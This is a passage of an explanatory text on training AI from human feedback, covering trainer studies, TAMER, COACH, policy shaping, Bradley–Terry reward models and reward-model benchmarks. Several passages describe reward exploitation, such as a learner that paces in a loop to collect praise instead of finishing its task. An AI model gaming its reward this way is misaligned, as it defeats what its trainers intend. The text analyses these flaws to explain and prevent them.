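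Early systems fed the button presses into an ordinary learning rule, as if they came from a formula. This sometimes worked, for instance in controlling a prosthetic arm and in an agent in an online chat room. But this approach assumes that people reward what the agent has just done, on a fixed scale, regardless of the agent's skill, and experiments with human trainers contradicted every part of that assumption.

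### Teaching Sophie to bake a cake

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to train Sophie, a simulated robot in a computer game. Sophie stands in a kitchen and can turn, pick things up, put them down and use one object on another. To bake a cake, Sophie must put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The game has about 10,000 states. Sophie learned by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.75. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs straight in the oven, ended the attempt with a reward of −1.

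At any moment, players could drag the mouse up to send a reward of up to +1 or down to send one as low as −1, but they couldn't give orders. They could also click on an object to show that the reward was about it. The learning rule ignored which object they clicked, and the researchers recorded the clicks only to find out what people meant. Players earned between $5 and $10, depending on how well Sophie could bake alone at the end, and all but one taught her the task.

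The instructions described the rewards as feedback, but many players used them as guidance. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. An empty bowl isn't progress towards a cake, so they must have meant "pick this up next". Q-learning can't use the reward that way. It would credit the action Sophie had just taken, such as turning to face the shelf. Eight players gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had last used.

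Players also gave much more praise than blame. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive. Most players already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly, so Sophie's improvement alone does not explain the imbalance. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people treated Sophie as a social being that needed encouragement, and several players told them they thought the robot would learn better from positive feedback. They also suggest that players may have stopped scolding Sophie because it seemed to do nothing. After a negative reward, Q-learning lowers a stored estimate, and the effect shows only when the agent is next in the same situation.

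The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected players to tire and give less feedback. The average over whole sessions was 0.77 rewards per action. Players said they gave more once they realised that their feedback was helping. Many also tried clicking on objects, but stopped when they noticed that it made no difference. Players studied the learner and adjusted to it, so the same action could earn a different reward early and late in a session.

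### Separate buttons for guidance and encouragement

If people want to send several kinds of message, a designer can give them several channels. In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal added a guidance signal to the game. A right click drew a yellow square around an object, and Sophie then chose among the actions that involved it. The click affected only the next choice, not the stored values. They also made Sophie reverse the last action after a negative reward, where possible, so that players could see that their scolding had an effect.

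Thomaz and Breazeal's follow-up study, whose main title is also *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested the guidance signal with a new group of users. The robot's learning improved significantly on several measures.

Thomaz and Breazeal also added a channel for general encouragement, separate from comments on a particular action. In the initial design, the learning rule still treated encouragement as ordinary reward, because the aim was to see whether people wanted such a channel. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, by Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, summarises the later experiments and reports that people did use it. People with an encouragement button were less inclined to encourage the agent through the main one, so the feedback on the main button came closer to what the learning rule assumes, and the agent learned better. This supports the idea that some of the praise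 for Sophie was meant to motivate, though it doesn't show how much.

### Praise that makes a learner go in circles

Generous praise can teach a standard learner to avoid finishing the task. Suppose a robot is five steps from a door. The trainer gives +1 for each step towards the door and says nothing when the robot steps back. The discount is 0.95. Walking straight to the door ends the task and returns

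1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ ≈ 4.5

If the robot steps forward and back forever, it gets praise on every second step, which returns

1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10.3

A learner that maximises its return will therefore pace up and down and never reach the door. One step from the door, stepping back and forth returns 0.95/(1 − 0.95²), or about 9.7, so a larger reward for arriving would have to be nearly ten times the usual praise to make the robot go in. A lower discount also helps, but only below about 0.62. At 0.75, the discount in Sophie's kitchen, a robot one step from the door would get 1 for going in and about 1.7 for pacing in front of it.

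A real trainer might scold the robot for turning back, which would reduce the loop's total reward. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested whether people scold enough to cancel the loop's reward. They asked 39 people to train cartoon dogs to reach a house by staying on a path and keeping out of the garden. Each person watched 24 single moves, each by a different dog, and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The researchers added up each person's responses along a six-step loop. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people.

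In another experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. The dog's moves were fixed in advance, and on the last day it walked the whole loop. The average total fell to +0.67, so people do get less generous with a learner they have watched for a while. But 24 of the 37 still gave a positive total, which would have made the loop worth walking. The dog completed only one lap, so the experiment doesn't show how long people would have kept praising it.

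In the single-move responses, Ho and colleagues found that 17 people praised correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 17 praised the dog just for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. A reward maximiser could exploit that praise by pacing, as in the five-step example. Only one person gave feedback suited to such a learner.

Most people did think that dogs care about totals. 92% said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises, roughly what the loop offered, to nothing at all. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use praise to comment on an action, telling the learner "that was right", and expect the learner to want to be right. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later developed the same contrast in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*.

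### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out how to reward progress without letting an agent gain extra reward by going in circles. Their method, *potential-based shaping*, uses the potentials Φ described in the previous section to give each step a bonus of γΦ(next state) − Φ(this state).

In the example of the robot and the door, the potential can be minus the number of steps left, so it is −5 at the start and 0 at the door. With γ at 0.95, the first step forward earns 0.95 × (−4) + 5 = 1.2. Stepping back to the start earns 0.95 × (−5) + 4 = −0.75. The robot is now penalized for stepping back, whereas the trainer in the earlier example gave no feedback when it did.

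With the second step discounted, one lap of forward and back earns 1.2 − 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.49. The lap also postpones the bonuses for walking straight to the door by two steps, which reduces their value from exactly 5 to 0.95² × 5, or about 4.51. That reduction equals what the lap earned, so the lap gains nothing overall. Pacing forever also returns exactly 5.

The cancellation doesn't depend on these numbers. For a loop from state A to state B and back, the bonuses add up to

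γΦ(B) − Φ(A) + γ(γΦ(A) − Φ(B)) = −(1 − γ²)Φ(A)

The potential of B cancels, which leaves the loss from delay with its sign reversed. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the sum is zero. The same happens on longer loops, because each state's potential is added once as the "next state" and subtracted once as "this state". Ng, Harada and Russell proved that such bonuses never change which policy is best, and that any other kind of bonus for single steps can change it in some environment.

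Potential-based bonuses don't work as the only reward. Going to the door and pacing forever would both return 5, so the robot would have no reason to finish. Some other reward has to express the goal, and the bonuses then help the agent find it sooner. The method is also hard to apply by hand, and people who praise a dog for being on the path aren't applying it. Cederborg and colleagues note that a person would have to track an enormous amount of information to make the total reward independent of the route.

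### Treating praise as a forecast

If people don't hand out rewards to be added up, the learning rule can interpret their feedback differently. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, in which the program learns to predict the trainer's feedback. Each button press is an example of the score this person gives to this action in this situation. In its simplest form, the update moves the prediction H part of the way towards the feedback f:

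H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α(f − H(s, a))

The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted score and ignores what might follow. This is reasonable if the trainer has already thought about the consequences, so that the feedback is a forecast of an action's long-run value. It also removes the loop problem. The robot near the door predicts 1 for a step forward and 0 for a step back, so it steps forward every time. A later version planned ahead, but it needed a model of the environment and special treatment for the end of a task.

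TAMER has trouble when a trainer's praise gets weaker. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. They first taught it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, which TAMER added together, and then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer then gave it a single reward, which was weaker than the earlier combined rewards, and it moved forward.

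Suppose the robot predicted 5 for staying and 3.5 for moving. It stays, and the trainer gives a single reward of 1, meaning "yes, well done". Because 1 is well below 5, the update lowers the prediction for staying. If the update goes halfway, that prediction drops to 3 and moving becomes the better choice.

### Treating praise as a label

*Policy shaping*, which Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, uses only the sign of the feedback. Praise counts as evidence that an action was right, and criticism as evidence that it was wrong. The method assumes that each judgement is correct with some probability C. If Δ is the number of positive judgements of an action minus the number of negative ones, the probability that the action is good is

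C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Cederborg and colleagues set C to 0.7. An action with no feedback then has a probability of 0.5, one praise raises it to 0.7, and two raise it to about 0.84. The agent also learns from the environment's ordinary reward by Q-learning, which gives a separate probability for each action. The program multiplies the two probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1. If Q-learning gives left and right equal probability, and the trainer has praised left twice and given no feedback on right, the agent goes left about 63% of the time.

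In their experiment, 26 volunteers watched recordings of the video game Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Learning agents then played 1,000 games using this feedback. For comparison, a simulated teacher, which the researchers call an oracle, judged the same recordings by checking each move against one strategy that always wins. An agent earned 500 points for winning a game and 10 for each food pellet, and lost 1 point every time step. The table gives the average score over the 1,000 games on two boards.

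| Source of feedback | One board | Other board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

People did better than the simulated teacher, which surprised the researchers. The simulated teacher had marked moves as bad because they differed from its own strategy, even when they were another way to win, while people approved of several good strategies. People also stayed silent about 30% of the time. When the researchers told people that Pac-Man would treat silence as approval, and asked them to press "bad" whenever Pac-Man could have done better, most of their advantage disappeared. Perhaps people then started to criticise moves that were good enough.

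The method assumes that people judge an action the same way however skilled the agent is. The Pac-Man experiment couldn't test this, because everyone judged the same recordings and nobody saw an agent improve. Cederborg and colleagues also admit that the judgements aren't independent, since a person who misjudges a move once is more likely to misjudge it again. If someone made the same mistake ten times, the program would treat the wrong judgement as almost certainly correct.

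### Treating praise as relative to current skill

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people's feedback depends on how skilled the learner has been so far. They told online participants that a virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at walking to a goal without crossing a forbidden area, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the last round, every dog took the same "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden area but wasn't the shortest. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average response to the first step of that round was positive for dogs that had been bad (+9.8) and negative for dogs that had been alright (−18.3) or good (−10.8).

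This resembles the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. Suppose three actions have long-run values of 0, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of about +5 when the agent nearly always picks the worst action, but about −5 once it nearly always picks the best. The best action's advantage shrinks toward zero as the agent picks it more often, much as trainers stop praising a dog that has learned its trick.

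The match isn't exact, though. A dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero, but people gave the "alright" dogs a clearly negative score, and the dog in Ho and colleagues' longer experiment still got praise for correct steps after two perfect days. People seem to compare an action both with the learner's past behaviour and with what they want it to do eventually.

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea and called it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It is the policy-gradient update from the opening section, with the trainer's feedback f in place of the return minus the baseline:

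θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a|s)

The trainer does the critic's job, so the program doesn't need to learn any values. Positive feedback, however small, always makes the action more likely, so a single weak reward can't undo earlier training as it did with TAMER.

MacGlashan and colleagues prove that this update reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the average feedback for an action equals its long-run value minus any amount that is the same for all actions in that situation. Advantage feedback meets this condition, and it still does when the trainer adds steady encouragement, because a constant amount of praise for every action cancels on average.

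Feedback equal to the immediate reward generally doesn't meet the condition. If a step earns nothing now but makes a later reward possible, its feedback is zero, so the update doesn't strengthen it. Right-or-wrong labels don't meet the condition either, because they leave out how much each action is worth. They still push the policy towards the right action if every situation has separate scores. But when situations share weights, as in a neural network, the labels give a trivial mistake as much influence as a serious one.

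For the TurtleBot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds, COACH had to allow for human reaction times of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. It applied each button press to the action six steps earlier and, with decreasing strength, to the actions before that. The influence of ordinary feedback of +1 or −1 halved in about half a second. The trainer could also reward a long sequence of actions with +4, whose influence took nearly four minutes to halve.

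The trainer taught the robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. For one, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave a +4 when it arrived. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined several parts. This is modest evidence for COACH, because the only trainer was a co-author who chose a style of feedback that suits it. COACH also needs a trainer who can judge the agent's current skill. People did this very well in Ho and colleagues' experiment, where their ratings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the dog's true ability, but the dog was walking around a small grid in plain view.

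The methods respond differently to the habits that these experiments found in trainers:

| Trainer's habit | TAMER | Policy shaping | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise gets weaker as the agent improves | Predicted score falls, and another action may overtake it | Weak praise counts as much as strong | Action still becomes more likely, but by less |
| Praises an improvement, then criticises it later | New criticism has to overwrite old praise | Praise and criticism cancel | Action becomes more likely, then less likely |
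| Praises every action equally | Familiar actions look better than untried ones | Familiar actions look better than untried ones | No average effect, but noisier learning |

### What later training kept

These methods need a person to watch the agent while it learns, which is practical for a two-minute robot lesson but not for a language model that produces millions of answers. Like TAMER, RLHF trains a network to predict human judgements, so training can continue when nobody is watching. It also commonly uses advantages, as COACH does, but a program calculates them from the policy's average score, so no trainer has to track the agent's skill.

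Praise loops are less of a problem when a whole answer counts as one action, because the task ends there and the immediate reward is also the long-run value. They can return when a system takes many steps to complete a task and its designers reward signs of progress.

Shifting standards remain a problem when people score answers. A person who judges each answer against what they have come to expect may score the same answer high one month and low the next. A user's thumbs-up has the same problem. Asking people which of two answers is better avoids the need for a fixed scale.

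## How comparisons become a reward score

People are more consistent when they choose the better of two things than when they score each one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave this as their main reason for collecting comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. When Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to score text for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the scores didn't consistently reflect fine differences in quality.

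Christiano and colleagues also needed to limit how much people had to judge, because an agent may need thousands of hours of play to learn an Atari game. They had the agent learn from the scores of a *reward model*, a network that predicts people's choices. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

### Short clips of robots and games

Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted in a simulation and used a policy-gradient method to learn from the reward model's scores. A program cut the agent's behaviour into clips of one or two seconds and showed them in pairs to a person, who could pick one, call them equal or decline to compare them. The reward model learned from all the answers so far, and the agent kept learning from the updated scores. The people were mostly contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and took three to five seconds per pair.

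Christiano and colleagues first used tasks that already had a reward formula, which they hid from the agent and used only to check the results. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the real reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. The agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better than a similar one trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car.

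The researchers then taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious reward formula, using 900 comparisons that took them less than an hour. For Atari, they estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

The researchers also tested whether comparisons make better training data than scores. A program supplied both kinds of label from the hidden formula, so the scores were exact. Comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the scores varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. Neither was consistently better on Atari. The test shows that a learner loses little by getting only comparisons, but since no people took part, it doesn't show whether people are more consistent at comparing than at scoring. That claim rests on the researchers' observations while collecting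 labels.

Christiano and colleagues had to keep collecting comparisons during training. When they collected them all at the start, the reward model learned only part of the task. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

### From GPT-2 to InstructGPT

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Labellers read a passage and chose the best of four continuations, which made better use of their reading time. With 5,000 such choices, GPT-2 learned to continue stories in a requested style, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarising was harder, and after 60,000 choices the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article, possibly because some labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

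Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, supervised their labellers more closely and collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. People preferred the trained model's summaries to those by the people who wrote the posts 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The trained model's summaries were longer, which accounted for part of the improvement.

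OpenAI then moved from summaries to instructions of all kinds. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on answers written by people, fitted a reward model to comparisons, and used that model's scores for reinforcement learning to produce InstructGPT. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Liu, Shi and Sun describe this sequence as standard, although newer methods such as direct preference optimisation don't use a separate reward model.

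### Building the reward model

For a language model, the construction goes like this:

1. One or more models write several answers to the same prompt. Stiennon and colleagues drew theirs from the current policy, the model they had started from, human writers and a few simpler systems.
2. A person picks the better answer. The dataset stores the prompt, the winner and the loser.
3. The developer copies a language model and removes its output layer. In GPT-2 that layer turned the network's internal summary of the text into 50,257 scores, one for each possible next word-piece. A new layer, called a *scalar head*, takes the same summary and produces a single number.
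4. The training program adjusts the network until winners tend to get higher numbers than losers.
5. The developer shifts all the scores by a constant, so that some familiar set of answers averages zero.

Starting from a language model matters because the reward model has to represent the meaning of the text it scores. In the large version of GPT-2, the internal summary is a list of 1,280 numbers, and the scalar head computes a weighted sum of them. Liu and colleagues point out that if the rest of the network stays fixed, step 4 is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the winner's list and the loser's. Developers usually train the whole network, though.

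Step 4 needs a rule connecting scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). This is the softmax formula from the opening section, with two answers in place of two actions. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of who will win. For video clips, Christiano and colleagues made r the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps in the clip, so that a judgement about a whole clip could train a reward for single steps.

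The *loss*, the quantity that training reduces, is the average over all comparisons of

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

When both answers have the same score, the model gives the answer the person preferred a 50% chance of being chosen, and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer is 2 points ahead, its chance is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it is 2 points behind, its chance is 12% and the loss is 2.13. The gradient that widens the gap is proportional to the probability the model gave the rejected answer, which is 0.50, 0.12 and 0.88 in these three cases. Training therefore changes the network most on comparisons where the model gave the person's choice a low probability.

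If everyone prefers A to B, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so training never quite stops pushing them apart. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, since people sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. The predicted probability therefore can't go above 95%.

Reusing the same answers in many comparisons can also make a reward model overfit, meaning that it fits its training examples but judges new ones less well. Four answers to one prompt make six pairs, but each answer appears in three of them, so the six choices carry less information than six unrelated ones. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such comparisons into one large dataset, a single pass through it made the reward model overfit.

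### From percentages to scores

To find the gap between two scores, we can run the formula backwards. If people prefer A to B with probability p, then

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose people choose answer A over answer B 80% of the time, and B over C 70% of the time. The gaps between their scores are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If C has a score of 0, B has 0.85 and A has 2.23. The model therefore predicts that people would choose A over C about 90% of the time, even though nobody has compared the two.

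But suppose people actually choose A over C only 60% of the time. That could happen if, for example, they compare A with B on accuracy but A with C on tone. A gap of 2.23 is then far too big, since 60% corresponds to 0.41, and shrinking it makes at least one of the other predictions wrong. Replacing σ with another rising curve wouldn't help. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A's lead over C must be larger than its lead over B, so any rising curve would put the figure for A over C above 80%.

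People prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, so the three answers are easy to rank. But no single score can reproduce how often people choose each one.

Training still produces scores. The table shows the scores that minimise the loss when each pair appears equally often, and when A and C appear together ten times as often as the other pairs.

| Pair | People's choices | Fit with equal numbers | Fit with ten times as many A–C pairs |
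|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 67% | 61% |
| B over C | 70% | 57% | 51% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% | 62% |

With equal numbers of each pair, every prediction is wrong by 13 points. With more A–C pairs, the A–C prediction improves, the others get worse, and the gap between the scores of B and C falls from 0.28 to 0.04. The people and their opinions are the same in both cases, so the scores changed because the mix of pairs did.

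Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that this holds in general. Minimising the loss finds the scores whose predicted percentages are closest to the real ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If some set of scores fits the real percentages exactly, training with enough data finds it. Otherwise, training finds the closest fit, and more of the same data doesn't remove the remaining error.

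They checked this on artificial data, some of which followed the Bradley–Terry model and some of which didn't. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for data that followed the model and 6.6 points for data that didn't, even though the learned scores were approaching the same target in both cases.

### When a single score fits exactly

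For an exact fit, the odds have to multiply. In the example, the odds are 4 to 1 for A over B and 7 to 3 for B over C, so they would have to be 28 to 3 for A over C.

Pukdee and colleagues give a way of collecting data that guarantees this. For each prompt, draw the winner from one source and the loser from another, without letting either draw affect the other. The score of an answer is then the logarithm of how much more often it comes from the winning source:

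r = log(probability among winners / probability among losers)

If an answer makes up 30% of the winners for a prompt and 10% of the losers, its score is ln 3, or about 1.1. A developer can set this up, for instance, by taking every winner from a strong model and every loser from a weak one. The Bradley–Terry model will fit exactly, but the score will measure how much an answer resembles the strong model's writing, including any habits unrelated to quality. Another common method, making the winner by correcting the loser, breaks the independence condition. Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a warning sign that the Bradley–Terry model may not suit the data.

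Even when the model suits the data, some comparisons are more useful for training it than others. Pukdee and colleagues found that margin and connectivity both matter. A large *margin*, the true gap between the scores, helps because a small error can't reverse it. *Connectivity* is roughly how well the pairs in the training data cover the differences that the reward model will later be used to judge. For example, if nobody compares a short answer with a long one, the data can't show how much people care about length.

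To see this in real data, they trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on a further set of comparisons from one of them, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback got 82% right. The model trained on SHP, which had the highest connectivity to the test, got 78%. Models trained on two safety-focused datasets got only 74% and 75%. Those datasets had larger margins than SHP but much lower connectivity. Another reward model supplied the test's correct answers, so these figures measure agreement with that model and not directly with people.

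### What the score does not measure

Adding 100 to every score leaves every predicted percentage the same, so comparisons can't determine where zero is. People also compare answers only to the same prompt, so the fit would be just as good if every answer to one prompt gained 5 points and every answer to another lost 3. A poem with a score of 4 is therefore not necessarily better than a proof with a score of 1.

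Comparisons between answers to the same prompt determine only the differences between their reward scores, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt would fit the comparisons equally well. This ambiguity does little harm in policy-gradient training, because the constant cancels out of the update on average.

Developers choose the zero point of the reward scale by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0, and InstructGPT's developers did the same with the answers their labellers had written. Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled the scores to have a variance of 1, so a gap of 1.39 between two scores no longer meant an 80% preference.

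An answer's score reflects how much people prefer it, not the probability that it is correct, so someone has to check that separately. If 80% of people prefer the neater of two wrong answers to a sum, the neater one still scores 1.39 higher.

The gap between two answers' scores depends on how reliably people choose the same one, not on how much more good it does, and people can agree completely about something trivial. If 99% of them prefer a letter without a spelling mistake, the gap is 4.6. If only 60% choose the safer of two pieces of medical advice because the danger is hard to spot, the gap is 0.4. A policy trained on these scores would gain over ten times as much reward from fixing the spelling as from giving the safer advice.

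### Ratings with built-in uncertainty

Some newer reward models are designed to give scores a fixed meaning. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the reward model keeps its language-model output layer and produces a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. The probability that one answer beats another is then the chance that a rating drawn from the first answer's distribution is higher than one drawn from the second's.

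On a scale from 1 to 3, the reward model might give answer A probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the three ratings, and answer B probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A wins if it gets a 2 and B gets a 1, or if it gets a 3 and B gets less than 3. The probability that A wins is therefore 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.63. Training raises this probability when people preferred A. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case of this method in which every answer's quality follows a bell-like curve of the same shape and only the curve's position varies.

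A wide spread of ratings shows that the reward model is uncertain, and two separate peaks can represent judges who disagree. A Bradley–Terry score is a single number, so it can't represent either. But comparisons alone don't establish how good an answer rated 3 is, so the developers labeled some answers "good", "normal" or "bad" and trained the model to keep its ratings in the matching part of the scale.

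The version with 32 billion parameters averaged 68.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 66.2% for GPT-4o, the best older system in the comparison. The extra quality labels raised the 32-billion-parameter version's average only slightly, to 68.9%. Their main benefit is letting a developer set a threshold for an acceptable answer.

### Reward models that write a critique first

An ordinary reward model outputs only a score, while a *generative reward model* writes a critique of the answers before judging them. Some generative models pick the better of two answers, and others rate each answer. Developers often train the pairwise kind by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the human choice and 0 when it doesn't.

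A model choosing between two answers can easily pick the right one for a bad reason. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared critiques written by models with human critiques of the same answers. In one example, a model correctly chose the first of two accounts of the causes of the French Revolution, but it praised that account's structure and described both as factually correct. The human critic had rejected the second account for its historical errors.

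According to Wang and colleagues, 20–30% of correct verdicts typically came with a flawed critique. The figure was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller model built for judging. Models very rarely reached the right answer to mathematics problems through invalid reasoning, because a lucky guess is much less likely.

These percentages depend on another language model, which decided whether the critiques matched. In a check on 49 examples, it agreed with the researchers' labels about 90% of the time. But a measure based on similarity would penalize a model's critique for identifying a real fault that the human critic had missed.

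Wang and colleagues then changed the training reward. A wrong verdict still earned 0 and a correct one earned 1, but a correct verdict now earned a bonus if its critique was close to the human one. Both models they tried this on became better at choosing the right answer. Because human critiques are expensive, they also trained another model to predict the bonus for examples without a human critique.

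### Testing reward models

The simplest test of a reward model is to give it pairs of answers it hasn't seen and count how often the better answer gets the higher score. RewardBench, released in 2024, did this with 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. High scores on it turned out to be a poor guide to performance on other benchmarks. One reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, got 94% on RewardBench but only 57–60% on three others, and GPT-4o did better on all three. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, which lists these figures, leaves RewardBench out of one of its averages because test material is known to have leaked into training data.

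A benchmark for reward models should also predict how good a policy trained on their scores will be. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

The successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), is harder. In most of its categories, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gets 25%. Its developers also tested whether the benchmark predicts how well reward models perform in two uses. One is *best-of-N* sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training. The other is training a policy on the reward model's scores with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method.

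The table shows five of their reward models, all built from the same family of language models as the policy and trained on similar prompts. The last two columns give results on a separate set of tasks.

| RewardBench 2 score | After PPO training | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 68.7 | 59.8 | 52.4 |
| 67.9 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| 64.8 | 59.9 | 51.7 |
| 60.0 | 59.5 | 53.6 |
| 60.0 | 60.1 | 52.2 |

The benchmark scores differ by almost 9 points, but the trained policies' scores differ by less than 1 point, and the reward model with the highest benchmark score didn't produce the best policy. Five models are too few to rule out a weak relationship. Other reward models, built from different language models or trained on different kinds of prompts, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-N sampling but did worse in PPO training. A developer who took the top model from a leaderboard could get a worse policy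 than one who trained a reward model from the policy's own family.

Accuracy predicts so little partly because it doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. A reward model that scores two answers 1.00 and 0.99 is as accurate as one that scores them 1 and −1, but the first gives the policy almost nothing to learn from unless the training program rescales the scores. Pukdee and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 in which language models learned better from rewards that varied more. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers also doesn't measure how the reward model will score the unusual answers a policy may find once it is trained to raise its score.

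Another property worth testing is *calibration*, or whether the probabilities implied by the scores match how often the reward model is right. If four answers have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the softmax formula gives the top answer a probability of 61%. With a well-calibrated reward model, the top answer should be correct in about 61% of such cases.

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured this for the reward models on RewardBench 2. The more accurate models were generally better calibrated, but the two rankings didn't match exactly. Accuracy and calibration were most closely linked for safety and for noticing off-topic answers, and least closely for mathematics and for following precise instructions. They suggest that in those two categories a small error can make an answer completely wrong, so a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether the answer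 is correct. They leave open whether better calibration leads to better policies.

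## What the score measures when judges disagree or err

A reward model can predict people's choices accurately and still give its highest scores to bad answers. The people choosing may want different things, overlook what matters in an answer, or believe a persuasive answer that is false. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help, because it only makes the model better at predicting the same choices.

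### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B. Sixty find A slightly better, by 1 point on a scale of how much good it does them. The other forty find A much worse, by 10 points. On average, the difference between A and B is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4

so B does more good. But if everyone picks the answer they prefer, 60% pick A, and the Bradley–Terry fit puts A's score ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 above B's.

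*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the similar example of a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. That saves most students a little reading, but the poorer ones lose information they need to afford college. The paper calls the student's income *hidden context*, meaning something that affects the feedback but isn't in the reward model's input.

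Comparisons sometimes reveal how strongly people feel, because people make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. Suppose 60% of people find A 1 point better than B, the other 40% find it 10 points worse, and each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry curve based on their own scores. The first group picks A only 73% of the time and the second almost never does, so A gets 0.6 × 73%, or 44%, of the choices and B wins. If people chose more consistently, as if every gap were twice as large, A would get 53% and win, even though it is worse on average.

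### The Borda count

With more than two answers, the fit no longer simply follows the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, if every pair appears equally often, the fit ranks answers by their *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

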